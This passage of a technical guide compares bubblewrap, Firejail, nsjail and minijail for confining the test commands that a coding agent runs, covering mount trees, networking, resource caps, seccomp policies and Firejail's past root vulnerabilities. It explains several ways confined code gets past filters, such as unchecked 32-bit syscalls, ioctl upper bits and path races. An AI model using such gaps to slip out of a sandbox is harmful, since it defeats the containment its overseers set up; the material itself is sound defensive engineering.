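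In Bubblewrap's README, cgwalters, one of its authors, says he thinks allowing files by path is a bad idea because users can manipulate paths in so many ways and administrators configure their systems so differently. The danger is greatest when the program that checks the path runs as root. It might confirm that `/home/ada/data` is an ordinary directory that belongs to Ada, but a malicious process could replace the directory with a symbolic link before the program mounts it. The program would then act on the link's target with root's power. Bubblewrap avoids this problem by opening files with the rights of the user who started it.

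Because Firejail runs as root, its privileged code has to enforce limits on its filesystem options correctly. According to its manual, `--whitelist` accepts a symbolic link in the home directory only if the user owns both the link and the file it points to. `--read-write` works only on files that belong to the current user, `--tmpfs` only on the user's own directories inside the home directory, and `--bind` only for root.

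The objection is weaker against path lists in themselves. Bubblewrap's caller must also supply a list of paths, and a symbolic link in a writable project can still cause the caller to mount the wrong directory. Bubblewrap has had a symlink flaw of its own, which a later section describes. But since bubblewrap runs without root, mounting the wrong directory exposes only what Ada could already reach.

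A list of hidden paths can also miss files created after the sandbox starts. Firejail expands a pattern such as `~/*.pem` only once, at startup, so if another program later saves a new key file that matches the pattern, the confined command can read it. A list of allowed paths avoids this problem because a new file is hidden unless it is inside an allowed directory.

### Nsjail builds the tree from a configuration file

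Nsjail accepts options on the command line, but a longer setup is easier to maintain in a file. The file uses the text form of Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, and has one `mount` entry for each part of the tree. For Ada's tests, `pytest.cfg` could contain this:

```
name: "ada-pytest"
mode: ONCE
cwd: "/home/ada/project"
time_limit: 1800

rlimit_as_type: SOFT
rlimit_cpu_type: SOFT
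rlimit_fsize_type: SOFT
rlimit_nofile_type: SOFT

envar: "PATH=/usr/bin"
envar: "HOME=/tmp"

mount { src: "/usr" dst: "/usr" is_bind: true }
mount { src: "/etc" dst: "/etc" is_bind: true }
mount { src: "usr/bin" dst: "/bin" is_symlink: true }
mount { src: "usr/lib" dst: "/lib" is_symlink: true }
mount { src: "usr/lib64" dst: "/lib64" is_symlink: true }
mount { dst: "/proc" fstype: "proc" }
mount { dst: "/dev" fstype: "tmpfs" rw: true }
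mount { src: "/dev/null" dst: "/dev/null" is_bind: true rw: true }
mount { src: "/dev/urandom" dst: "/dev/urandom" is_bind: true }
mount { dst: "/dev/shm" fstype: "tmpfs" rw: true }
mount { dst: "/tmp" fstype: "tmpfs" rw: true }
mount { src: "/home/ada/project" dst: "/home/ada/project"
        is_bind: true rw: true }
```

The agent then starts the tests and sets the two caps:

```
nsjail --config pytest.cfg --detect_cgroupv2 \
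    --cgroupv2_mount \
      /sys/fs/cgroup/user.slice/user-1000.slice/user@1000.service \
    --cgroup_mem_max 2147483648 --cgroup_mem_swap_max 0 \
    --cgroup_pids_max 200 \
    -- /usr/bin/pytest
```

As with bubblewrap, nsjail's file tree contains only what the mount entries add. A copy of the configuration schema in Go's package index shows that entries are read-only unless they contain `rw: true`. They are also mandatory by default, so nsjail stops if a source directory is missing. Nsjail has no equivalent of bubblewrap's `--dev`, so the file lists each device separately. Python's multiprocessing module needs `/dev/shm` for its semaphores.

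nsjail creates new user, mount, PID, network, IPC, UTS and cgroup namespaces by default, so the file doesn't mention them. It also clears the environment, so the two `envar` lines set the search path and a home directory.

The four `rlimit` lines are needed because nsjail's default limits suit a small network service or a hacking contest better than a test suite. According to the help text in Google's README, a process can write files of up to 1 MB and have up to 32 files open. Each process also gets 4 GB of address space and 600 seconds of processor time, and the whole jail ends after 600 seconds. A coverage report or a compiled library could easily exceed 1 MB, and the agent would see a write error unrelated to the code. With `SOFT`, nsjail keeps the limits that Ada's account already has. Android's nsjail configuration for building the AndroidX libraries also keeps the existing limits,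 and it removes the time limit.

The long path in the command points nsjail to the part of the cgroup tree that systemd has delegated to Ada. Without it, nsjail would try to create a cgroup at the top of the tree, where only root may do so. A GitHub discussion uses the same method to limit processor time. The method works from a desktop terminal that already runs under `user@1000.service`. An SSH login usually belongs to a different branch, and the kernel blocks Ada from moving a process out of it. In that case she can put the `systemd-run` lines from the bubblewrap example before `nsjail` and leave out the cgroup options.

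People who copy nsjail's introductory examples get a much weaker sandbox. The first command in the current README, Google's *NsJail*, uses `--chroot /`, and the sample configuration file mounts the host's whole tree read-only. Both would stop an agent from deleting Ada's home directory but leave it visible. If the jail used her own user ID, the tests could read her SSH keys. nsjail removes the network by default, so the tests couldn't send the keys anywhere, but they could copy them into any directory the jail lets them write to, including the project. An older copy of the configuration schema from Chromium marks the setting behind `--chroot` as deprecated and recommends bind mounts.

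Ada should also use a recent version of nsjail. The protection of `/usr` and `/etc` depends on read-only mounts, which nsjail has enforced more reliably since version 3.6, according to NewReleases' *nsjail-3.6*.

### Minijail needs a prepared directory or Landlock

Minijail can build a similar tree, but it needs a directory in which to place the mounts. An administrator creates this directory once:

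```
sudo mkdir -p /srv/pytest-root/{usr,etc,proc,dev,tmp,home/ada/project}
sudo ln -s usr/bin usr/lib usr/lib64 /srv/pytest-root/
```

The tests then start like this:

```
sudo systemd-run --scope --quiet \
    -p MemoryMax=2G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=200 \
  minijail0 -T static -u ada -g ada -n \
    -P /srv/pytest-root \
    -b /usr -b /etc -b /proc -d -t512M \
    -b /home/ada/project,,1 \
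    -p -l -e -N --uts \
    --env-reset --env-add PATH=/usr/bin --env-add HOME=/tmp \
    -- /usr/bin/env -C /home/ada/project /usr/bin/pytest
```

`-P` makes the prepared directory the root of the file tree. Each `-b` adds a bind mount, which is read-only unless the argument ends in `1`. The project's does, so the command can write there. `-d` creates a small `/dev`, and `-t512M` provides a 512 MB `/tmp` instead of the default 64 MB. Programs can't run from this `/tmp`, so a test that compiles and runs a program there will fail. `-p`, `-l`, `-e`, `-N` and `--uts` create the PID, IPC, network, cgroup and UTS namespaces, and `-u` and `-g` switch from root to Ada's account.

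Minijail normally applies some restrictions through a library that it loads into the new program, but `-T static` makes it finish the setup before the program starts. The launcher's manual page, ChromiumOS's *minijail0* (2016), lists no option for setting the working directory, so the example uses `env -C` to enter the project.

Minijail's ready-made mount profile, `minimalistic-mountns`, doesn't meet Ada's requirements. According to the manual, it includes `-b /`, which mounts the host's root file system read-only. If Ada's home directory is on that file system, the tests can read everything in it that she can. Chromium's guide recommends the profile as a good first default for system services. Exposing the root file system does little harm on ChromeOS, where each service has its own user account and file permissions protect other files.

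Running minijail without root is harder. In *Can't get minijail0 working without bind-mounting /* (Frysinger, 2025), Mike Frysinger replied from a Chromium address to Demi Marie Obenour, a user who had tried it. With an unprivileged user namespace, the kernel refused one of minijail's mounts. With an in-memory file system mounted over `/`, minijail couldn't find the program to run. The minimal profile worked under `sudo`, but Obenour objected that it did no real sandboxing because it mounted all of `/`. Frysinger confirmed that the profile mounts all of `/`, suggested checking the machine's limits on user namespaces, and argued that an empty file tree is only one of a sandbox's many layers. That argument is fair for a system service, but a coding agent's command runs under the developer's own account, where the file tree is the layer that protects the developer's keys.

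Minijail can also do without root if it uses Landlock instead of a new file tree:

```
minijail0 -T static -n --fs-default-paths \
    --fs-path-rx=/usr --fs-path-ro=/etc --fs-path-rw=/dev \
    --fs-path-advanced-rw=/tmp \
    --fs-path-advanced-rw=/home/ada/project \
    -- /usr/bin/env -C /home/ada/project /usr/bin/pytest
```

The project needs "advanced" write access because basic write access doesn't allow creating files or directories, and pytest creates a cache directory on its first run. Tests that compile and run a program inside the project would also need `--fs-path-rx` for it.

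This version meets only part of Ada's list. The tests can't open her SSH keys, but they share her network, can see her other processes, and still need a systemd scope for the caps. Landlock also permits any kind of action that a policy doesn't cover, and minijail's developers didn't add its rule for truncating files until 2026, according to the change list on Google's project page. With an older minijail, a test can therefore empty a file in Ada's home directory that it isn't allowed to read.

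Obenour also asked whether bubblewrap could handle the namespaces while minijail added only Landlock and a seccomp filter. Frysinger saw no reason it couldn't, as long as minijail's settings permit what the setup requires. Bubblewrap has to start first and run minijail inside the sandbox, because a process under Landlock cannot mount anything. Firejail also supports Landlock, but its manual calls the support experimental and recommends it only as an extra layer.

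### Network access between all and nothing

In each of the complete examples, the tests run in an empty network namespace. With bubblewrap, Firejail and nsjail, the namespace's loopback interface is active, so a test can start a web server on `127.0.0.1` and connect to it. That address refers to the sandbox's own loopback interface, so the tests can't reach a database on Ada's machine.

A socket with a path in the file tree works across network namespaces, as Chromium's guide explains, so a confined command can use it if the sandbox mounts it. If Ada's PostgreSQL server has its socket in `/run/postgresql`, she can add that directory to the bubblewrap command with `--ro-bind`, and the tests can use the database without a network. A confined command can reach an agent's network proxy the same way. The program at the other end runs outside the sandbox with its own rights, so Ada should mount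 a socket only if she trusts that program to handle a hostile request safely.

Sharing the host's network is the simplest way to let the tests download packages. In the examples, Ada would add `--share-net` for bubblewrap or `-N` for nsjail, or remove `--net=none` for Firejail or `-e` for minijail. The tests could then reach the whole internet as well as every service on her machine and local network, including development servers that have no password because only local programs were meant to use them. They could also connect to abstract sockets, which the mount namespace can't hide because they have no path.

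Firejail and nsjail can give a sandbox its own network interface. Firejail's `--net=eth0` creates a virtual network card with its own address on the local network. Nsjail's `--macvlan_iface eth0` does much the same but needs root. The sandbox looks like another computer to Ada's router. The tests then can't reach services that listen only on her machine's loopback address, but they can still reach her printer, her file server and the internet.

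Nsjail's `--use_pasta` option connects the sandbox to the network through pasta, a program that provides networking without root. Pasta runs outside the sandbox and passes traffic between the sandbox's virtual interface and ordinary network connections on the host. Since version 3.6, nsjail's developers can include pasta in the nsjail program. For a coding agent, pasta is more practical than a separate interface because Ada can turn it on from her own account. It gives the tests a working connection but doesn't limit them to a list of permitted websites.

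Only Firejail has a built-in firewall. `--netfilter` applies a set of rules to the sandbox, and the default set rejects incoming connections but allows almost all outgoing ones. That makes sense for a browser, but it wouldn't stop a malicious package from uploading Ada's source code. Firejail also comes with `nolocal.net`, a set that blocks the local network. Ada can write her own rules, but they work with IP addresses, which large package registries share with many other websites. All of these rules need a separate network interface, so `--netfilter` has no effect in a sandbox that shares the host's network.

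Firejail's `--netlock` writes firewall rules automatically. It monitors the program for one minute, then allows only the addresses the program contacted during that time. The manual's example is Tor Browser, which stays with one server for weeks. The option works badly for a coding agent because most test runs end within the minute, and a malicious package can connect before the rules take effect.

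Landlock can also restrict network access. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, its network rules apply to TCP ports, so a policy could allow port 443 for encrypted web traffic but could not distinguish the npm registry from an attacker's server on the same port. Chromium's list of minijail's Landlock options contains only file rules.

### Memory, processes and time

Firejail, nsjail and minijail can all set rlimits, the kernel's older resource limits, but these are poor substitutes for a cgroup in enforcing Ada's two caps. Firejail's `--rlimit-as=2g` limits each process's address space but not the total. It can also stop harmless programs. Node.js, for example, may fail to start because it reserves much more address space than it uses.

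The process limit has the opposite problem, because `--rlimit-nproc=200` covers all the processes of the user who started the sandbox, according to Firejail's manual. Ada's browser and editor may have used up the 200 before pytest starts. The tests would then pass or fail depending on what else she is running, and an agent would have trouble finding out why.

Firejail's manual describes the program as integrated with control groups (cgroups) but lists no option that sets a group's limits. A header file in Unplugged's copy of Minijail's source code declares a library function that adds the confined process to an existing cgroup. A developer who builds an agent around the library could call this function, but something else has to create the cgroup and set its limits.

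A cgroup can also limit processor time. Nsjail's `--cgroup_cpu_ms_per_sec 800` limits the tests to 800 milliseconds of processor time per second, or 80% of one core, and systemd has a similar `CPUQuota` setting. For an agent on a laptop, a low priority is often enough. Nsjail uses the lowest by default, so the tests run at full speed when the machine is idle and slow down when Ada needs the processor.

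Stopping an endless loop also requires a time limit. Nsjail has one by default, and Firejail has `--timeout`. The manual pages for bubblewrap and minijail list none, so the agent has to stop the command itself and should make sure that background processes stop too. The systemd scope is convenient for this because systemd can kill everything in it at once.

None of the four tools limits the total amount the tests can write to the project. Firejail, nsjail and minijail can limit the size of each file, and bubblewrap can limit the size of an in-memory directory with `--size`, but a faulty test can still fill Ada's disk by writing thousands of small files.

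### Features by tool

"Default" means that the tool does this without a specific option, and "optional" that the caller has to ask for it.

| Feature | Bubblewrap | Firejail | nsjail | minijail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree contains only listed mounts | Default | Absent, but can empty single directories | Default | Optional, with a prepared directory |
| Rest of the user's home hidden | Default | Optional | Default, unless the caller mounts `/` | Optional |
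| System directories read-only | Optional | Default | Default for each mount | Default for each bind mount |
| Ready-made settings | Absent | Default, by program name | Optional, as example files | Optional, two mount profiles |
| Temporary overlay on the project | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Landlock file rules | Absent | Optional, experimental | Absent | Optional |
| Other processes hidden | Optional | Default | Default | Optional |
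| Separate IPC namespace | Optional | Optional | Default | Optional |
| Environment cleared | Optional | Absent | Default | Optional |
| No network | Optional | Optional | Default | Optional |
| Host's network shared | Default | Default | Optional | Default |
| Separate network interface | Absent | Optional | Optional, needs root | Absent |
| User-space networking with pasta | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent |
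| Firewall rules | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Limits for each process | Absent | Optional | Default | Optional |
| Memory and process caps for the whole sandbox | Absent | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Time limit | Absent | Optional | Default, 600 seconds | Absent |

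## How does each tool restrict system calls?

Ada's sandboxes limit the files and networks that pytest can reach, but without a seccomp filter her tests can still make almost any system call and exploit bugs in much of the kernel. Only her Firejail sandbox has a filter so far.

Suppose a developer wants the same small policy in all four tools. It should refuse `mount` and `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another. It should let tests create Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, but no other kind of socket. A test that starts its own web server on `127.0.0.1` would fail, because connections to that address use an internet socket.

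### What a filter can check

A seccomp filter is a program in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction set originally designed for selecting network packets. The filter receives each system call's number, its raw arguments and other data, including the processor architecture, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*.

If a test calls `openat` to read `/home/ada/.ssh/id_ed25519` on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, the filter receives the system call number, 257, a code for the architecture, and arguments that include the memory address of the file name. The filter can't read the name itself because BPF programs can't follow pointers. This limit prevents a race in which another thread replaces the name after the filter checks it and before the kernel opens the file.

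ChromeOS developers have run into the same limit with `mount`. A service that mounts USB drives must be allowed to call `mount`, and seccomp then can't restrict which paths it mounts, according to Chromium's guide. The guide recommends SELinux, another access-control system in the kernel, for such services.

Sockets are easier to restrict because the first argument of `socket` is a plain number that the filter can compare directly. It is 1 for a Unix socket and 2 for an IPv4 socket.

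The architecture matters because it determines which call a number refers to. On these processors, `ptrace` is number 101 for a 64-bit program but 26 for a 32-bit one. If a filter refuses 101 without checking the architecture, a test could switch to the 32-bit convention and call `ptrace` anyway.

Ada's policy also has gaps that checking arguments can't close. Since 2019, Linux has had a second set of mount calls, including `fsopen`, `fsmount` and `move_mount`. A program can also create a socket without calling `socket` by using io_uring, the fast input and output interface described earlier. A real policy would have to refuse `io_uring_setup` and the newer mount calls too. Most of the examples below leave out these rules to stay short.

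### What happens to a call

The filter returns one of several results for each call:

| Result | Effect |
|---|---|
| Allow | The kernel performs the call |
| Log | The kernel records the call, if logging is on, and performs it |
| Error | The kernel skips the call, and the program gets an error number chosen in the filter |
| Notify | The program waits while a supervisor outside the filter decides |
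| Kill | The kernel ends the thread or the whole process |

Two more results, trap and trace, send the program a signal or pass the call to a debugger.

When a filter kills a process, a shell usually reports exit status 159, which means signal 31, "Bad system call", and an agent can recognize that number. If the filter returns an error instead, the cause is harder to diagnose, because "Operation not permitted" can also come from ordinary file permissions.

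Child processes inherit the filter. A process can add more filters if the existing ones allow it, but these can only tighten the restrictions because the kernel uses the most restrictive result.

With the notify result, a separate supervisor program can check file paths by reading them from the sandboxed program's memory. It has to copy each path before checking it and then open the file itself. Otherwise, the sandboxed program could still change the path after the check but before the file is opened. The Linux kernel documentation warns more generally that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

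### Bubblewrap loads a compiled filter

Bubblewrap has no default filter and no policy language. Its `--seccomp` option takes the number of an open file that contains a compiled BPF program, so the caller has to write and compile the policy. The usual tool for this is the C library libseccomp:

```c
#include <errno.h>
#include <seccomp.h>
#include <sys/socket.h>
#include <unistd.h>

int main(void) {
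    scmp_filter_ctx f = seccomp_init(SCMP_ACT_ALLOW);
    uint32_t no = SCMP_ACT_ERRNO(EPERM);

    if (!f
        || seccomp_rule_add(f, no, SCMP_SYS(ptrace), 0)
        || seccomp_rule_add(f, no, SCMP_SYS(mount), 0)
        || seccomp_rule_add(f, no, SCMP_SYS(socket), 1,
                            SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_NE, AF_UNIX))
        || seccomp_export_bpf(f, STDOUT_FILENO))
        return 1;
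    return 0;
}
```

The program starts by allowing every system call, then adds three rules that return EPERM, the error for "Operation not permitted". The last rule blocks `socket` only if its first argument is not `AF_UNIX`. Libseccomp adds the architecture check itself. By default, the resulting filter kills 32-bit programs on a 64-bit machine.

Ada compiles the policy once and opens the result as file 9 each time she starts the sandbox:

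```
gcc policy.c -o make-policy -lseccomp
./make-policy > policy.bpf
bwrap [the earlier options] --seccomp 9 \
    /usr/bin/pytest 9< policy.bpf
```

Writing a system call filter for bubblewrap is a lot of work for someone who just wants to sandbox one command. An agent's developers can do it once for all their users, and Claude Code and Codex both add their own filters.

If a caller gives `--seccomp` more than once, bubblewrap uses only the last filter, according to the Arch Linux manual page. To combine a general filter with a project-specific one, the caller must pass each with `--add-seccomp-fd`. Every filter except the last must allow the `prctl` call that installs the next one.

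The manual also recommends a filter for callers that leave out `--new-session`, for instance to keep Ctrl-C working in an interactive terminal. The filter should block TIOCSTI, the `ioctl` request that feeds keystrokes to the terminal. It should compare only the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit request argument, because the kernel ignores the rest. If it compares all 64, a hostile program can set an upper bit to get past the filter, and the kernel will still carry out the request.

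### Firejail has a built-in deny list

Ada's Firejail command already blocks `ptrace` and `mount`, because `--seccomp` loads a built-in deny list. She only has to add `--protocol=unix`, which checks the first argument of `socket` and blocks all but Unix sockets.

The table shows the main contents of Firejail's default list, based on the filter printed in its manual and a later change that added the newer mount calls.

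| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inspecting other processes | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `perf_event_open` |
| Mounting and changing the root directory | `mount`, `fsopen`, `move_mount`, `pivot_root`, `chroot` |
| Loading kernel code | `init_module`, `finit_module`, `bpf` |
| Rebooting or replacing the kernel | `reboot`, `kexec_load` |
| Setting the clock | `settimeofday`, `clock_settime` |
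| Direct hardware access | `ioperm`, `iopl` |
| Swap space | `swapon`, `swapoff` |
| Kernel-held keys | `add_key`, `request_key`, `keyctl` |
| Placing memory on particular processors | `mbind`, `move_pages`, `set_mempolicy` |
| Older asynchronous input and output | `io_setup`, `io_submit` |
| Other calls that few programs need | `userfaultfd`, `open_by_handle_at`, `vmsplice` |
| Obsolete calls | `uselib`, `create_module`, `_sysctl` |

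The printed filter does not block io_uring, but Ada can block it with `--seccomp=io_uring_setup`. The list of blocked calls depends on the Firejail version. According to Firejail's *RELNOTES*, version 0.9.80, released in March 2026, reorganized the groups of calls used to build the list. It also added `--debug-syscall-groups`, which is the safest way to check what an installed copy blocks.

Ada can change the list in several ways:

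- `--seccomp=@clock,mkdir` adds the calls in the `@clock` group and `mkdir` to the default list.
- `--seccomp='!chroot'` keeps the default list but allows `chroot`.
- `--seccomp.drop=ptrace,@mount` replaces the default list with a shorter one.
- `--seccomp.keep=read,write,...` refuses everything except the named calls.

On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, Firejail installs a second copy of the default list for 32-bit programs. A custom list needs its own 32-bit version, which Ada can set with `--seccomp.32.drop`, for example. Alternatively, she can use `--seccomp.block-secondary` to refuse all 32-bit system calls.

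By default, Firejail returns EPERM for a blocked call. Before version 0.9.63, it killed the process instead, and the filter printed in the manual still ends with that action. According to the manual, returning an error makes Firejail slightly weaker against an intruder, who can try something else, but it lets a profile block calls a program doesn't need without killing the program when it attempts them. Ada can still choose to kill the process or just log the call.

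A user can also choose a different error for a particular call, which can mislead an agent. In one of the manual's examples, a filter makes `unlinkat` return "No such file or directory", so `rm` reports that a file doesn't exist just after `ls` has listed it.

Ada's command also includes `--restrict-namespaces`, which installs another filter. This filter reads the arguments of `clone`, `unshare` and `setns` to check whether the program is requesting a new namespace. The newer `clone3` call keeps its options in memory, where the filter can't read them. According to Debian's manual page, Firejail therefore answers every `clone3` call with ENOSYS, the error for a call that the kernel doesn't have. The standard C library then falls back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check. If the filter returned EPERM instead, ordinary programs might fail to start a thread.

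### Nsjail compiles Kafel

Nsjail includes a compiler for Kafel, so Ada can write her policy as text:

```
POLICY agent {
    ERRNO(1) {
        ptrace,
        mount,
        socket(domain, type, protocol) { domain != 1 }
    }
}
USE agent DEFAULT ALLOW
```

She passes this to nsjail with `--seccomp_string`, and nsjail compiles it to BPF when it starts. A policy consists of action blocks, each with a list of calls. `ERRNO(1)` returns EPERM (error number 1). The names in parentheses label the arguments of `socket`, and the expression in braces tests one of them. `USE` applies the policy, and `DEFAULT` sets the action for any call that no rule matches.

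An expression can combine tests with `&&` and `||` or check individual flags. For example, `mmap { (prot & PROT_EXEC) == 0 }` matches only requests for memory that isn't executable. If several rules match a call, the first one applies. Policies can use other policies and include files, and an `ON` clause limits a rule to particular architectures.

If a Kafel policy has no `DEFAULT`, the default is `KILL`, so a deny list without that line kills the caller on almost any system call. `DENY` also kills the caller rather than returning an error. According to Kafel's README, both actions end only one thread, so a test runner with several threads might hang instead of stopping. `KILL_PROCESS` avoids this by ending the whole process. Kafel also uses the kernel's own names for system calls, which sometimes differ from the familiar ones. The README's example allows `newfstat`, where a programmer would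 expect `fstat`.

That example is a shell that is allowed only a couple of dozen system calls and is killed if it makes any other. The shell starts and its built-in `set` command works, but `id`, which prints the current user, fails with "Bad system call".

### Minijail lists what a program may do

Minijail's policy file has one system call per line, and by default the kernel kills the process if it makes a call that isn't in the file. Ada can't just name the calls she wants to refuse. She has to list everything the tests need:

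```
read: 1
write: 1
openat: 1
mmap: 1
execve: 1
# ... every other call that the tests need ...
socket: arg0 == 0x1; return EPERM
ptrace: return EPERM
mount: return EPERM
```

A `1` allows a call with any arguments. The `socket` line allows the call if its first argument is 1 and otherwise returns an error. Without the last two lines, calling `ptrace` or `mount` would kill the process. Ada passes the file to `minijail0` with `-S`.

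Chromium's guide contains an abridged policy for `mtpd`, the ChromeOS service that exchanges files with phones and cameras. The policy lists 14 calls and forbids memory that is both writable and executable, because attackers often use such memory to run their own code.

Few people could write such a list from memory, so Minijail's developers provide a script that generates it. Ada would first record her tests with strace, a program that logs system calls:

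```
strace -f -e raw=all -o pytest.strace -- /usr/bin/pytest
generate_seccomp_policy.py pytest.strace > pytest.policy
```

The recording contains only the system calls the tests made during that run. If no test crashed, the policy may lack the calls a program makes when it aborts, so Minijail's guide to the script advises developers to trigger failures as well. The calls a program makes can also depend on the hardware. Programs can often read the clock without a system call, but on some machines, including some virtual ones, they need one. A policy that Ada records on her laptop could therefore kill the same tests on a cloud server.

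Developers can build a minijail policy from the kernel's audit log instead of from strace output. They run their tests under minijail with an empty policy and the `-L` option, which logs each unlisted call but allows it. A script then turns the log into a policy. This requires Linux 4.14 or later and a debug build of minijail, so it won't work with most prebuilt packages. The log entries also don't include arguments, so developers add separate audit rules to record them for calls such as `socket` and `mmap`, where the arguments matter.

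Both methods run the program without an effective filter. If Ada doesn't trust a package, she should record it inside the bubblewrap sandbox from the previous section, which at least hides her keys and blocks network access.

### Why minijail installs its filter late

Most Linux programs are dynamically linked, so they load the C library and other shared code when they start. Loading this code takes system calls that the program may never need again. If minijail installed the filter before the program started, the policy would have to allow all of those calls.

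Minijail uses LD_PRELOAD, an environment variable that tells the system to load an extra library into a new program, to load its own library. This library installs the filter after the C library has finished its setup, so the policy can be smaller and stricter because it doesn't have to allow calls used only during setup. Firejail uses a similar method when its filter would block a call that Firejail itself needs, such as `execve`, which starts a program.

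Because the filter is installed late, it doesn't cover code that runs during startup. This matters little for ChromeOS services, but a hostile program could exploit it. A coding agent also gains less from the smaller policy. The agent usually starts a shell, which starts Python, Git or a compiler. These all inherit the filter and load their own libraries under it, so the policy has to allow the startup calls anyway. Ada's earlier minijail command uses `-T static` to install the filter before the program starts, and she loses little by doing so.

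Minijail can also load a compiled filter with `--seccomp-bpf-binary`. Minijail and bubblewrap both take plain BPF instructions, so Ada should be able to reuse the `policy.bpf` file she made for bubblewrap. This would give her a deny list without a long policy file.

### Should an agent use an allow list or a deny list?

An allow list gives stronger protection than a deny list because it also blocks calls its author didn't know about. It works well for `mtpd`, which always does the same job. It is harder to write one for an agent, which might run pytest, then a Rust compiler, then a package manager that downloads a program nobody has profiled. Even the rule against memory that is both writable and executable could stop Node.js, which compiles JavaScript to machine code as it runs.

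Allow lists also need regular updates. Nsjail's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *google/nsjail*, contains nearly the same shell example as Kafel's README, but it allows `openat` as well as `open`. Current versions of the standard C library use `openat` to open files, so Kafel's version would probably kill the shell before it showed a prompt. Glycin, the image library mentioned earlier, only has to decode pictures, yet GNOME's *glycin 2.0.8* (2026) still had to allow `fchmodat` for some Apple silicon machines and `time` for a debugging tool.

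A deny list breaks fewer programs than an allow list, but it permits each new system call until someone adds that call to the list. Firejail's list blocked `mount`, but sandboxed programs could still make the newer mount calls until a change to Firejail added `fsopen`, `move_mount` and five others.

Firejail's profiles give a rough idea of what restrictions ordinary software can run under. Of the 1,342 profiles counted in Firejail's README, 1,213 (about 90%) use a seccomp filter, but only 320 forbid memory that is both writable and executable. The profiles are mostly for desktop programs, so the figures for development tools could be quite different.

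The container system Docker has a default filter that allows a long list of system calls and returns an error for all others. Fuchsia's *seccomp default* preserves an old copy of it. The list is broad enough for most software, so the filter is a good starting point for an agent's developers if they're willing to keep it up to date.

For Ada, a deny list that returns errors is more practical, but her example policy would add little to her bubblewrap sandbox. The tests there have no capabilities and can't create a user namespace, so `mount` fails anyway, and `ptrace` can reach only processes in the same sandbox. Refusing `ptrace` would also stop the agent from using debuggers such as gdb. Firejail allows debuggers with `--allow-debuggers`, but only on Linux 4.8 or later, because a bug in older kernels let a program use `ptrace` to bypass the filter completely.

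Blocking io_uring would be more useful, given how often it appeared in the exploits submitted to Google. `bpf`, `userfaultfd`, the kernel keyring calls and the less common socket types are also sensible to block, since few builds or tests use them. Even with this filter, the agent could still reach most of the kernel's ordinary file, memory and process code.

### Programs with their own sandbox

Some programs that an agent runs create their own sandbox, which an outer filter can block. Chrome is the most common example in web development. Its sandbox may need `chroot`, which Firejail's default list blocks, and new namespaces, which `--restrict-namespaces` blocks. Ada can allow those calls, but then the tests can reach more of the kernel. The alternative is to start Chrome with its own sandbox turned off, but then a malicious web page that exploits the browser can reach everything the tests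 can, including the project's source code.

Running Bubblewrap inside Firejail causes similar trouble. Since version 0.9.78, released in January 2026, Firejail has replaced `bwrap` inside its sandboxes with a dummy program, because glycin's attempts to use the real program caused problems. The `--allow-bwrap` option restores it. If a coding agent running under Firejail uses the system's copy of bubblewrap to confine its commands, it may get the dummy, and the separate sandbox around each command could be missing.

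Glycin turns its sandbox off if `bwrap` reports "setting up uid map: Permission denied", an error that appeared when users started LibreOffice on Debian. This keeps pictures visible on a desktop, but an agent that gets the same error should refuse to run the command.

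## What flaws have been found in Firejail, and what did its setuid design contribute?

Firejail has 18 vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. In early 2026, Debian's *Information on source package firejail* listed all of them as resolved. The newest dates from June 2022, and Debian's package tracker showed no open security issue in late November 2026. Eleven could give an ordinary user root, and all eleven depended on Firejail being setuid.

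The official descriptions vary in precision, so sorting the flaws takes some judgment. The record for CVE-2017-5180 reproduced in AKAOMA's *firejail_project CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists only "sandbox-escape attacks", while the same flaw is listed as a root exploit in Firejail's release notes. Several other records say that a local user could "gain privileges", which for a setuid root program almost certainly means gaining root.

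| CVE | Fix released | Result | Cause | Needed setuid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-10117 | Feb 2016 | Root | Any user could mount an empty file system over a system directory | Yes |
| 2016-10119, 10120, 10121 | Feb 2016 | Root | Everyone could write to shared directories or files that Firejail set up | Yes |
| 2016-10123 | Feb 2016 | Root | Race in `--chroot` when the kernel lacked seccomp | Yes |
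| 2016-9016 | Oct 2016 | Sandbox escape | A confined program could type into the user's terminal | No |
| 2016-10118 | Dec 2016 | Damaged system file | `--chroot` accepted the machine's own root directory | Yes |
| 2016-10122 | Dec 2016 | Root | A display server ran as root with the user's environment variables | Yes |
| 2017-5180 | 7 Jan 2017 | Root | Firejail handled a file in the user's home directory as root | Yes |
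| 2017-5207 | 7 Jan 2017 | Root | `--bandwidth` ran a shell of the user's choice as root | Yes |
| 2017-5206 | 7 Jan 2017 | Weakened filter | Kernel bug that `--allow-debuggers` exposed | No |
| 2017-5940 | 15 Jan 2017 | Root | Incomplete fix for CVE-2017-5180 | Yes |
| 2019-12499 | May 2019 | Damaged Firejail program | A sandbox that root started could empty Firejail's own file | No |
| 2019-12589 | May 2019 | Weakened filter | A confined program could rewrite the stored seccomp filter | No |
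| 2020-17367 | Aug 2020 | Unwanted file write | Firejail misread where its own options ended | No |
| 2020-17368 | Aug 2020 | Unwanted commands | Firejail passed arguments to a shell without protecting special characters | No |
| 2021-26910 | Feb 2021 | Root | Race between checking a directory and mounting an overlay | Yes |
| 2022-31214 | June 2022 | Root | `--join` trusted a fake sandbox | Yes |

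If Firejail had run with only the user's rights, none of the eleven root flaws would have given an ordinary user root. Firejail could still have followed the wrong link or mounted the wrong directory, but the kernel would have checked each step against that user's permissions. A twelfth flaw, CVE-2016-10118, also needed setuid and let any user empty `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists the machine's DNS servers.

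The other six could occur in an unprivileged sandbox too. CVE-2019-12499 requires the administrator to start and later stop the sandbox as root.

The severity scores in these records are a poor guide to what matters on a developer's laptop. CVE-2019-12499 has the highest score of the 18, 9.3 out of 10, though it can be exploited only under unusual conditions. CVE-2022-31214, which let any user who could run Firejail become root, has a score of 7.2, and the root exploit of January 2017 has only 4.6.

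### Mistakes in code that ran as root

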